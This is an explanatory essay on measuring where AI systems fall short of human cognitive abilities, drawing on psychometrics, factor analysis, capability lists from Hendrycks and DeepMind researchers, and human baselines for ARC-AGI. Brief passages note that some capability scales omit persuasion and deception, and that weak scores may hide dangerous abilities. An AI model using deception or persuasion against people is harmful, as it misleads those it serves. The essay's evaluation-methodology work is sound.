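# Diagnosing where AI systems fall short of human cognition, and what to do with the result

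## What a capability-gap diagnosis is

A capability-gap diagnosis compares an AI system with people, one mental ability at a time. The evaluator divides cognition into abilities such as reasoning, memory and visual processing, tests the system and a sample of people on each, and reports where the system falls short. Much of the approach comes from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities through tests.

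*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to two OpenAI models. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition; the paper takes it to mean an AI that matches a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its abilities. The paper scores ten broad abilities, each worth a tenth of the total. From GPT-4 (2023) to GPT-5 (2025), the total rose from 27% to 57%, but the score for long-term memory storage stayed at zero. This ability covers learning new things and retaining them; a typical question asks what topic came up in yesterday's conversation.

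Nobody could work that out from the 57% total. Because the ten abilities have equal weight, a system that completely lacks one loses only ten points and could still score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a system with that score and a zero for storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the separate scores along with the total. Someone who wanted an assistant for a project lasting several weeks might well care more about the ten points GPT-5 lost on storage than about the other 33. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so these scores describe the state of things in 2025.

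A *domain* is one of the ten broad cognitive abilities on the evaluator's list. A *human baseline* is the measured results of a stated group of people on the same tasks as the system, under the same conditions. A *capability gap* is a domain in which the system scores below the chosen baseline by more than the measurement error. Whether a system has a gap can depend on whom the evaluator tested, because a system may score below university graduates but above the average adult.

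A *capability profile* shows a system's level in every domain. Researchers call a profile *jagged* when some levels are far above the human baseline and others are far below it. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) give the example of systems whose language models hold far more factual knowledge than any one person, but which remain unreliable at perceiving and acting in cluttered, natural surroundings. People have uneven profiles too, but an employer interviewing adults can more or less assume ordinary perception and reasoning, which is unsafe to assume of an AI system.

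### Capability and performance

*Performance* is the score a system gets on a given test under given conditions. *Capability* is the best the system can do when given good prompts, suitable tools and enough time. Evaluators can't observe capability directly, so they infer it from performance, usually over many tasks, and can overestimate or underestimate it.

In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) rated the image generator DALL-E 2 at expert level because it produced better pictures than most people can draw. They thought most users would get worse results. Good prompts were hard enough to write that skilled prompt writers could sell theirs in online marketplaces. An evaluator who typed in a few plain requests would have underrated the system, and might have reported a capability gap when the requests had caused the poor results.

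Performance can also exceed capability. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks with a scoring rule) of small games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the goal. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game using a hand-crafted harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. It scored 0% on an unfamiliar game, so most of the credit for the 97.1% belongs to the people who wrote the harness.

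A high score can also mislead because the model was trained on the test items or close copies of them, or because a strong ability compensates for a weak one. For example, engineers can feed a model a very long text so that it need not remember anything from earlier sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that this one breaks down on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. It does help users on tasks that need less context, but a score achieved with it is weak evidence about the model's memory.

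A capability profile covers what a system can do and leaves out what it tends to do. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, uses "propensities" for traits such as willingness to take risks, and calls for separate tools to evaluate them.

### Why a single score explains so little

Prunty and colleagues argue that a score of 85% on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, does little to explain why a system failed the remaining items or predict how it will do on new ones, especially ones that differ from the test. In the high jump, they point out, knowing that an athlete can clear two metres is far more useful than knowing that she has cleared 85% of her attempts, because the height lets anyone predict how she will do at three metres.

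Suppose a high jumper whose limit is two metres makes twenty attempts, seventeen at 1.80 m and three at 2.10 m. She clears 85% of them. The next day the organisers set ten bars at each height, and she clears 50%, although her ability has not changed. A much weaker jumper, with a limit of 1.60 m, also clears 85% if seventeen of his twenty bars are at 1.50 m and the other three are above his limit. The percentage depends on both the jumper's ability and the organisers' choice of heights. Most benchmarks do not record how much of which ability each item demands, which is the equivalent of the bar's height.

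A test item may require several abilities at once. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that understanding a film takes hearing, vision and working memory. If a system gives the wrong answer about a film, it may have misheard a line, misread a face or lost track of the plot, and the score is the same in each case. To find the cause, the evaluator needs tasks that test these abilities separately.

Prunty and colleagues concede that the analogy is simplistic. Real systems rarely have a sharp limit, and Burnell and colleagues note that the same system can give very different results when it repeats a complex task. An estimated level is best read as the point around which success becomes less likely. The level still gives a basis for predicting how the system will do on a task outside the test, which the percentage alone does not.

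### The steps and the uses

A full diagnosis goes through five steps.

1. Choose the abilities. An ability that is missing from the list can never turn up as a gap.
2. Measure people on the tasks, with the same instructions, answer format and tools that the system will have.
3. Estimate the system's level in each domain from its results on individual items, allowing for how much each item demands.
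4. Check that any gap is real. A low score may come from a poor prompt, from chance, or from a task that in fact tests something else.
5. Summarise the domains as a profile and, if a single number is wanted at all, as a total.

Burnell and colleagues describe a shorter protocol in which evaluators test the system, collect human baselines, and then build the profile. The order of the first two stages makes little difference provided the tasks and conditions match. But evaluators must choose which abilities to test before they start, and a mistake in that choice affects every later stage.

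People use the result in three ways. Researchers can use it to decide what to work on next. An organisation can use it to decide which work to give the system, which is what Prunty and colleagues built their method for. And a developer or regulator can use it to argue that the system can't cause some harm because it lacks an ability the harm requires. This is known as an inability argument. Wrongly diagnosing a gap is much more harmful in this last case, because it may leave a real danger without safeguards.

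All these uses assume that a system that is weak on the tests will also be weak at real-world tasks. Burnell and colleagues have good theoretical reasons to expect this, because a system that cannot plan should struggle with long, multi-step tasks. They also say that empirical work has yet to demonstrate such links, and that cognitive tests are no substitute for trying the system on the actual job.

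### Two opposite errors

Readers of a profile can mistake a strength for proof of generality. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, recalls that in the 1970s many researchers thought chess required the whole range of rational thought. In people it does draw on planning, memory and several kinds of learning. But IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by searching through possible moves, and neither the program nor the knowledge of how to build it carried over to anything except similar board games. Chollet explains that no human is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn, and we are right to think that person could learn other things. We can't assume the same of a program, because it may have reached the same level by another method.

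The opposite error is to take a gap as proof of general weakness. A person who could store no new memories would have trouble with nearly everything, but GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage and full marks for mathematics. Morris and colleagues note that all people fail at some tasks and are still generally intelligent. They also warn that the order in which AI systems acquire skills may matter for safety, such as when a system gains strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise allow that some strategically important kinds of AI could arrive before AGI, including one able to engineer a pandemic pathogen. A low total score, or a zero in one domain, is not a good reason to feel reassured about such a system.

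Both errors come from expecting abilities to go together. There is a good deal of evidence that they do in people, and the lists of domains come from that same evidence.

### Where the method comes from

At the start of the twentieth century, Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon devised the first intelligence test to distinguish children with mental disabilities from children with behaviour problems. Charles Spearman noticed that people's results on seemingly unrelated tests were correlated and proposed a single general factor, *g*, to explain it. Analysts use factor analysis, the statistical method that grew out of this idea, to look for a few underlying quantities that would explain the correlations among many test scores. If people who do well on one kind of memory test also tend to do well on others, the analyst infers a common memory factor. Over a century of such work led to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll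 theory, which has *g* at the top, broad abilities such as memory and visual processing in the middle, and narrow skills at the bottom. The ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues derive from the middle layer.

However, these correlations were measured in people, and Prunty and colleagues point out that psychometric tests assume the test-taker is a human adult. Capabilities also correlate to some extent in AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Ilić and Gignac on this, as well as Ren and colleagues, who found in 2024 that many AI capabilities rise together with the computing power used in training. GPT-5's zero shows how incomplete the correlation can be.

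Chollet's 2019 paper gave AI researchers a different reason to look beyond scores. He argued that a developer can reach any level of skill at a known task by building in knowledge of it or supplying more training data. His example is a lookup table that matches each new situation to the most similar one it has stored. With unlimited data, the table could master any video game while having almost no ability to generalise. OpenAI Five came close to this in practice. It trained on 45,000 years of play at the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players, but within days of its public release, players below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably.

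Chollet concluded that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and its experience. A test should therefore use tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen. Burnell and colleagues similarly call for private test sets. But Chollet advised against using the human list of abilities as a strict template, and he would have left out reading and writing because people acquire them through experience. Hendrycks and colleagues include both, so researchers have not settled whether a diagnosis should cover what a system already knows or only how well it learns.

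*Levels of AGI*, which Google DeepMind researchers published in November 2023, distinguishes two things that people tend to conflate when they talk about "human-level AI". *Performance*, or depth, is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill. *Generality*, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which it reaches that level. The scheme also has a level 0 for software without AI.

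| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
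| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None yet |

A general system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, so its rating is a poor guide to its best or worst domains. The language models of September 2023 were competent at short essays and simple coding, but Morris and colleagues rated them as emerging overall. They suggested that developers publish the mixture of levels for each model, which is close to a capability profile.

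They did not supply the test, and they left open which tasks should count and what share of them a system must pass. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 that the scheme treats systems as either narrow or general, and they proposed five grades of generality. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the scheme with making generality an explicit axis, but says it lacks a set procedure for revising the levels or the choice of benchmarks.

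Revision matters because tests become outdated quickly. Every frontier model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark launched in March 2026. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with a harness that let it carry its own notes forward. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found that nearly half showed saturation, meaning they no longer separated the best models from one another.

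## Choosing the list of abilities to test

Benchmarks stop being useful within a few years, but a list of abilities can outlast its tests. If AI systems saturate a test of working memory, for example, an evaluator can replace it with a harder one without changing the list. Researchers have based such lists on human intelligence testing, cognitive science more broadly, and the scores of AI systems.

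### Ten domains from intelligence testing

In Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory (CHC), reasoning is in the middle of three layers, or strata. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) places it below the general factor *g* and above narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence or solving a logical syllogism.

The theory builds on Raymond Cattell's distinction between fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, and crystallised knowledge, which they accumulate by learning. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) recounts how John Carroll surveyed many factor-analytic studies in 1993 and arranged their results in the hierarchy.

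Factor analysis begins with a table of scores that has a row for each person and a column for each test. The analyst assumes that every person's scores follow the equation

x = Lf + e

where x contains the person's scores on all the tests and f contains their levels on a smaller number of hidden factors. L contains the *loadings*, which express how strongly each test depends on each factor, and e is error, including anything peculiar to a single test. Nobody can observe the factors or the loadings, so the analyst searches for the loadings that best reproduce the correlations between the tests. Suppose that, on standardised scores, a vocabulary test loads 0.8 on a factor and a general knowledge test loads 0.7. If the tests share nothing else, they should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. A much higher correlation would suggest that they have a second factor in common.

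In people, the resulting factors also correlate with one another, and CHC explains this by placing *g* above them. A single component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human test scores, and Krakauer cites evidence that estimates of *g* from different sets of tests correlate above 0.95. Psychologists disagree about what *g* is. Some think it reflects a real property of the brain, such as its processing speed. Others think that any two tests draw on overlapping sets of simpler processes, and that this overlap is enough to produce the correlations. An evaluator can use the middle stratum without deciding which view is right.

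Factor analysis works from differences between people, so it can't detect an ability that all of them have to the same degree. If everyone in the sample can tell a cup from a spoon, scores on a test of that ability won't vary, so they can't correlate with scores on any other test. This weakness matters more for AI, because an AI system may well lack an ability of this kind.

Hendrycks and colleagues took ten domains from this stratum. Three concern memory: working memory, and the storage and retrieval of long-term memories. Two concern the senses: visual and auditory processing. The other five are speed, mathematics, general knowledge, on-the-spot reasoning, and reading and writing. Each domain has narrower parts. For example, general knowledge consists of commonsense, science, social science, history, and culture, worth two points each. CHC is practical because the publishers of almost all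 major clinical intelligence tests had moved towards it by the 2000s, so psychologists have already built many tasks that isolate one ability at a time. Hendrycks and colleagues specify the tasks but supply no fixed dataset, and evaluators can use whatever good tests exist at the time.

"A Definition of AGI" weights its ten domains equally to reward breadth, which Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory does not require. As a result, 30 of the 100 points go to general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, which consist largely of what people learn at school.

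### Ten faculties from cognitive science

The Google DeepMind list of March 2026 also draws on laboratory experiments, brain imaging, computational models and studies of patients. Studies of patients can reveal divisions between abilities that would hardly show up in the scores of healthy adults. For example, Burnell and colleagues separate low-level vision, such as detecting edges and colours, from high-level vision, such as recognising objects, and cite research on visual agnosia, a disorder in which people can see an object but not recognise it.

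Their list has eight basic faculties:

- perception: taking in and processing information from the senses
- generation: producing text, speech, movements or computer commands
- attention: concentrating on some information and ignoring the rest
- learning: acquiring new knowledge and skills
- memory: storing information and retrieving it later
- reasoning: drawing valid conclusions
- metacognition: knowing about one's own thinking, and monitoring and controlling it
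- executive functions: planning, suppressing habitual responses and switching between tasks

Two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, require several of these at once.

Good tests exist for some abilities on the list, including perception, problem solving and knowledge of the world. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Metacognition, for example, includes estimating how likely an answer is to be right, noticing a mistake, and remembering where information came from. A benchmark that records only whether the final answer is correct measures none of these. DeepMind is working with academics on new tests, but for now an evaluator who adopts the list can't properly fill in four of its ten entries. The published profile should mark them as untested, because readers could take a blank to mean that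 the system doesn't fall short there.

### How the two lists differ

Both lists have ten entries, but many abilities appear in different places, and some appear on only one list.

| Ability | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | No domain; part of the definitions of reasoning and working memory | Basic faculty |
| Metacognition | No domain; the nearest item is avoiding invented answers, under memory retrieval | Basic faculty |
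| Social cognition | Theory of mind (working out what others think), under reasoning | Composite faculty that also includes cooperation, negotiation, persuasion and deception |
| Speed | Domain | Outside the list, but measured for every faculty |
| Motor skill | Left out, apart from moving a pointer, under speed | Part of generation |
| Learning | Part of long-term memory storage | Basic faculty, separate from memory |
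| Working memory | Domain | Part of executive functions |
| Planning | Part of reasoning | Part of executive functions |

Some of these differences are only in how abilities are grouped. Whether planning counts as reasoning or as an executive function matters little, as long as someone tests it and reports the result separately.

The treatment of learning matters more in practice. GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage could mean that the model failed to take in new information or failed to keep it. An evaluator using the DeepMind list would have to find out which. Burnell and colleagues call it a failure of learning if a system can recall old facts but can't update them, and a failure of memory if it learns something and later loses it. They admit that the two may be hard to separate in a test, but a developer trying to fix the system would want to know which had occurred.

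The disagreement over speed is about what belongs to the mind. A system may answer slowly because it thinks inefficiently, or because it has old hardware and a poor network connection. DeepMind therefore does not treat speed as a faculty, but recommends measuring it everywhere, since a system that fixes a bug in a minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly leave out motor skill and touch because they want to assess the mind, not its sensors and actuators. The DeepMind list includes control of a body or robot but does not cover touch in any detail. Someone diagnosing a household robot would have to extend either list.

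For safety, the most important difference is probably in social cognition. None of the domains in Hendrycks and colleagues' scale covers persuasion or deception, so a system could become far better at either without scoring higher.

Both lists also start from what people can do, which leaves little room for abilities that people lack. As one exception, Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind added text perception as a separate kind of perception, because language models receive text directly, in chunks called tokens, whereas people read with their eyes or fingers. They expect AI systems to develop further abilities that don't fit the list.

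### Factor analyses of AI systems

Evaluators could derive the list by running factor analysis on AI results instead of starting from human abilities. The analyst treats each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. If some models do well on one group of benchmarks and other models do well on a different group, the two groups probably need separate entries on the list.

Ryan Burnell, who later led the DeepMind work, was among the first to try this. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the results of 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension, and core language modelling (predicting text). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) points out that these three factors fitted the data less well than social scientists normally require, as one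 would expect from so few models. The comprehension factor also correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so it may largely have measured model size.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, tested whether CHC fits language models. They took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard, removed near-duplicates, and compared the remaining 591 on 12 tests. According to Kearns, they assigned the tests to CHC-style abilities such as fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, and reading and writing, but could not get this grouping to fit the data. They settled on a general factor, which accounted for about 66% of the variance, and a second factor that combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge. They concluded that the general factor reflected achievement, or accumulated knowledge, more than intelligence.

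That result is weak evidence against applying the CHC domains to language models, because the benchmarks were not designed to separate CHC abilities. Scores on a "reasoning" test that also requires a lot of knowledge will reflect both abilities in any population.

Krakauer asked whether the general factor changes over time, using 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks. Only 42% of the possible scores were available. Among the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, one component explained 90% of the variance, far more than in people. Scores on all the benchmarks tend to rise together as newer models improve, but after Krakauer removed this trend, the component still explained 77% of the variance.

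The "fall" in the paper's title comes from splitting the models by period. On four benchmarks, the main component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. The second group includes models trained to reason at length before answering, which may have made some abilities less correlated. But four models are too few to establish this, as Krakauer says, and when newer models are added to the earlier ones instead of being analysed separately, the component never explains less than 90% of the variance.

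After removing the general component, Krakauer found that competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science questions, and school arithmetic with short programming tasks. Most of the remaining correlations were negative, which Krakauer interprets as specialisation hidden beneath the general factor. However, much of this negative correlation results from removing the component. The five benchmarks load almost equally on it, so each model's leftover scores must add up to nearly zero. Five quantities of similar spread that add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25, and Krakauer's average is −0.24. The pairings might still be meaningful, but they were not stable. The leftover correlation between competition mathematics and graduate science was 0.92 for the models up to March 2024 and 0.13 for those of the following six months.

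Kearns analyzed a much larger sample of 4,395 openly available models, using their scores on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles and language problems. A standard factor analysis produced one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance. Kearns suspected that this factor was a stand-in for model size, so the next analysis included the number of parameters as a cause of the capabilities. It also rescaled the scores, because they follow an S-shaped curve as ability increases. Small models do little better than guessing, large ones approach 100%, and the same gain in ability raises the score most in between. With both changes, three factors replaced the dominant one, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

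Kearns attributes the improvement partly to the treatment of size. However, the thesis also reports a version with the rescaling alone, and its three main factors have 41%, 37% and 14%, so the rescaling evidently accounts for most of the improvement. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to infer the structure of AI abilities directly from benchmark results, because the number of important factors depended on how the scores were expressed. The new capability estimates also predicted unseen subtasks somewhat better than an existing method, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64).

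None of these studies provides a list that an evaluator could adopt. They disagree on the number of factors, and they can only find abilities that their benchmarks cover. They all used text benchmarks, and an analysis of mathematics, coding and science questions could not have revealed the gap in memory storage that Hendrycks and colleagues found, however many models it included. The studies are more useful for checking a list drawn up by other means.

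### Construct validity

Psychologists call an ability such as reasoning a *construct* because nobody can measure it directly, the way we measure height. *Construct validity* is how well a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Kearns describes two checks that go back to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl.

Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate with one another, which is called *convergent validity*. A model that is above average on one mathematics benchmark should be above average on others. These scores should also correlate more strongly with one another than with scores on tests of other abilities, which is called *discriminant validity*. If a mathematics benchmark correlates just as strongly with a history quiz as with other mathematics benchmarks, its scores do not show that the models have a separate mathematical ability, even if the models solve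 the problems.

AI benchmarks pass the convergent check fairly easily but often do poorly on the discriminant one, because scores on nearly all tasks correlate with each other. Kearns found an average correlation of 0.64 between the subtasks, and still 0.48 after allowing for size. The correlation was 0.93 between two tasks that involve looking up the attributes of listed objects, but only 0.11 between a task about sports and a logic puzzle about liars.

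Philosophers of psychology disagree about what makes a test valid, and Freiesleben compares three positions. Denny Borsboom holds that the ability must really exist in the test-taker and must cause the scores. This is hard to show for language models, because researchers studying their internals have mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours, such as addition, rather than for reasoning as a whole. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask whether the evidence justifies the conclusions people draw from a score. Cronbach and Meehl define an ability by its expected relations to tasks and to other abilities, which they call a *nomological network*.

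Freiesleben favours the network because it gives evaluators something definite to do before they write any questions. For reasoning, they would note that it includes induction, deduction and planning, and that it should be related to but distinct from working memory. They would then see that a benchmark of only number sequences tests just part of reasoning. Researchers often instead collect whatever questions are available and name the ability afterwards.

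### The case against human tests for AI

A test can be valid for people but not for AI systems. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests for AI instead. They compare current practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot is dead.

Their argument rests on *measurement invariance*, the requirement that a test work in the same way for every group that takes it. They describe the score on item *i* as

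Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where ξ is the test-taker's true level of the trait, λᵢ is the item's loading, αᵢ is a constant for the item, and εᵢ is noise. Invariance means that the distribution of scores at a given true level is the same in every group:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Suppose a person and a language model understand English equally well, and a comprehension test includes a question about the letters in a word. The model receives tokens rather than letters, which Burnell and colleagues link to the trouble such systems have with spelling, so it will tend to do worse on this question than the person. The item is therefore not invariant, and a test full of such items would show a comprehension gap that does not exist. Researchers can check for this by estimating the loadings separately for people and for models and seeing whether they match.

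Sühr and colleagues see two reasons to expect a mismatch. Psychologists calibrate a test on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, and AI systems don't belong to it. The trait may also be a poor fit, because psychologists arrived at it by studying creatures with bodies and social lives. Sühr and colleagues also say that exam results encourage misplaced trust. They mention the publicity over language models and the bar exam, and three lawyers whom a US judge sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had made up.

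Their most detailed example is about personality. On a five-point questionnaire, average human scores in one reference sample were between 2.89 and 3.66. Some questions are worded in reverse, so a model that gives the same answer every time also gets an average near the middle, which looks human.

The example is convincing for personality, where there are no right answers. It is less convincing for tests of ability. A system can't solve an unfamiliar equation by always choosing the same option, and if it solves the equation, it has done so whether or not it has anything like human intelligence. The objection is stronger at the next step, when an evaluator handles coverage by testing a few tasks and assuming that the result holds for the whole domain. A century of correlations supports that assumption for people, but the evidence for AI systems is much weaker, as Ilić and Gignac's failure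 to fit the CHC abilities suggests.

The DeepMind list defines abilities by what a system achieves rather than how, which avoids part of the difficulty. A system that reliably forms and carries out plans therefore counts as able to plan, even if nothing inside it resembles human planning, and Burnell and colleagues don't need to claim that a model has human traits. They still need evidence that their planning tests predict success at other planning tasks. They recommend testing each faculty with several tasks in different formats, which helps.

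The definition is also awkward when a system has tools. If it answers a history question by searching the internet, it has achieved the result, but Burnell and colleagues accept that the test no longer measures memory. The objection applies more strongly to Hendrycks and colleagues, because they set out to establish whether AI systems have the same underlying abilities as people.

Another reply is that any list is provisional. Burnell and colleagues call theirs a starting point, and Freiesleben recommends beginning with CHC and letting the AI version diverge from it as results come in. Readers will interpret a word such as "reasoning" in its human sense whatever the evaluator intended, so it is safer to start from that sense and record the departures. Treating the list as provisional is reasonable if someone revises it. For instance, if several tests of one domain don't agree across many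 models, the evaluator should split the domain.

Sühr and colleagues do not yet offer an alternative list. They say researchers must first decide whether to treat a model as an individual or as a population, and what a representative sample of models would be. One popular leaderboard has about 4,500 models, many of them variants of a few originals. This also casts doubt on the factor analyses. Kearns used 4,395 models from that leaderboard, and closely related models add less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Evaluators also cannot assume invariance between models. MMLU contains 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so extra training in law could raise a model's total score without making it more intelligent.

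Until there is an established alternative, lists of human cognitive abilities are a good guide to what to test. But they give little reason to assume that an AI system that succeeds on a few tasks in a domain will succeed on the rest.

### Choosing for a purpose

An evaluator who wants to compare AI systems with an educated adult and track progress over the years can use the list of Hendrycks and colleagues mostly as it is, because it has defined tasks and weights, and published results for comparison. The DeepMind list covers more of cognition, but the evaluator has to find or build tests for the faculties that lack them. That effort may be worthwhile for a laboratory choosing what to research, especially one that suspects a weakness in learning or metacognition.

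An organisation considering a system for a particular job should start from the abilities the job requires. Suppose a travel company wants a system to handle complaints by phone. The system will need to understand speech, remember a customer's earlier calls, negotiate, recognise when it doesn't know the answer, and respond without long pauses. Hendrycks and colleagues' list covers speech, memory and speed but not negotiation. DeepMind's list includes negotiation and knowledge of one's own limits, and treats speed separately. The company can combine entries from both because it doesn't need a total score that others can compare. It could also consider the 18 ADeLe scales, which rate how much of each ability a task demands.

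For a safety argument, the evaluator should start from the harm and ask which abilities it requires. For email fraud, these include persuasion and deception, which a general list may lack. The evaluator should also ask whether an AI system could cause the same harm in a way no person would, because a list of human abilities may omit the ones the system would use.

The evaluator should settle the list before seeing any results, and use at least two tests in different formats for each ability. If scores are available for a varied set of models, the evaluator can check whether scores on tests of the same ability correlate more strongly with one another than with scores on the other tests. Merging two abilities that can't be told apart this way is reasonable in a short summary but risky in the underlying records, because abilities that have risen together in every model so far may not do so in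 the next one.

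## Measuring people on the same tasks

Once the evaluator has tests for each ability, people need to take them too, because adults often score far below the near-perfect results an evaluator might assume. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses Buckner's word "anthropofabulation" for the bias of scoring machines against an inflated idea of human competence. An evaluator with this bias will report gaps in the system that most people also have.

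### Whom to compare with

The comparison group can be a representative sample of adults, well-educated adults, specialists, or the best person available. A representative sample is the right group for finding out whether a system lacks an ability most people have. Specialists are a better choice if the system will do specialist work. A result from the best person available mainly shows that a task is humanly possible, which helps rule out broken questions.

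The choice can reverse the diagnosis. Suppose a system scores 70% on a reasoning test. Adults in general average 60%, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average) of 15 points. The system's distance from the average, in standard deviations, is

z = (70 − 60) / 15 ≈ 0.67

If the scores follow a bell curve, the system scores higher than about 75% of adults. Suppose specialists average 85% with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The system is then two standard deviations below their average and scores higher than only about 2% of them. The evaluator would report no gap against adults in general and a large one against specialists.

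Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind propose testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the United States. They want a broad sample to capture the full range of human ability. They limit it to adults with this education so that the results apply to real-world situations, which often call for knowledge that people develop in adulthood and through formal education. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with a "well-educated adult", which sounds like a higher standard, but Burnell and colleagues say that existing efforts, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance.

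### DeepMind's protocol

The DeepMind protocol requires that people and the system receive the same instructions, worked examples (if any), response format and tools. An independent third party should audit the private test items and the results. Some tasks should be easy for people, and others should test the limits of their ability.

The evaluator then calculates, for each of the ten faculties, what percentage of the human sample the system outperforms. Burnell and colleagues interpret three possible profiles:

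- Below the median in at least one faculty: the system has a significant weakness and will probably struggle in some real-world settings.
- Above the median in all ten: the system matches at least half of the sample in every faculty and will probably do well in many settings.
- At the 99th percentile in all ten: the system matches almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues would still want further scrutiny, because no practical sample captures everything people can do.

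The paper mentions a stricter test, in which the system must match the best human score in every faculty, but the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

Scoring above the median in all ten faculties is much harder than matching a typical person. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would score above the median in all of them. Human abilities are correlated, so the share is higher. With normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, it would be one in eleven. The other ten would each fall below the median in at least one faculty, so a system that does the same has a gap there but may still be as capable overall as an average adult.

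### How many people to test

A percentile is an estimate, and its precision depends on the number of people in the sample. If the evaluator simply counts how many of them the system outperforms, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the true share of the population that the system outperforms and n is the number of people tested. For the system at the 75th percentile, p is 0.75. With 10 people the standard error is about 14 percentage points, and with 400 it is about 2. Two standard errors either side give a range of roughly 71% to 79% with 400 people. With 10, the range runs from just under 50% to the top of the scale, so the evaluator can't be confident that the system is better than the average adult.

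Small panels are even less useful at the extremes. A system that outperforms 90% of adults will beat all ten members of a randomly chosen panel about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), so beating all ten is poor evidence that a system is at the 99th percentile.

The formula assumes that the evaluator picks people at random from the group of interest. Testing four hundred students from one university would give a precise estimate of how the system compares with students there, but that could be far from the figure for adults in general. The system's score is uncertain too. On a test with 100 questions, a score of 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 points, which testing more people would not reduce. A score of 65% would have put the system at the 63rd percentile instead of the 75th.

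### Human tests for ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver studies a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025) tested 407 volunteers in a conference room, up to 34 at a time. After a short tutorial, the volunteers worked for 90 minutes. They received $115–150 for taking part, plus $5 for each task they solved. They solved 62% of the 13,405 grids they attempted, and the median time on each was 2.3 minutes. Occupation, programming skill and mathematical background had no clear relationship with the results, so testing engineers rather than other adults, for example, may not make much difference on this test.

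The researchers kept a task only if at least two people had solved all or part of it within two attempts, the same limit that AI systems get. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), about nine or ten people tried each task on average. The results table that ARC Prize (2025) published at the benchmark's launch listed two human scores, 60% for the average member of the human panel and 100% for "at least 2 humans".

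The 100% follows from the rule for keeping tasks. It does not mean that anyone solved all of them, and a task can pass even if most people fail it. Suppose each person has a 20% chance of solving a particular task, and ten people try. The chance that at least two succeed is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ ≈ 0.62

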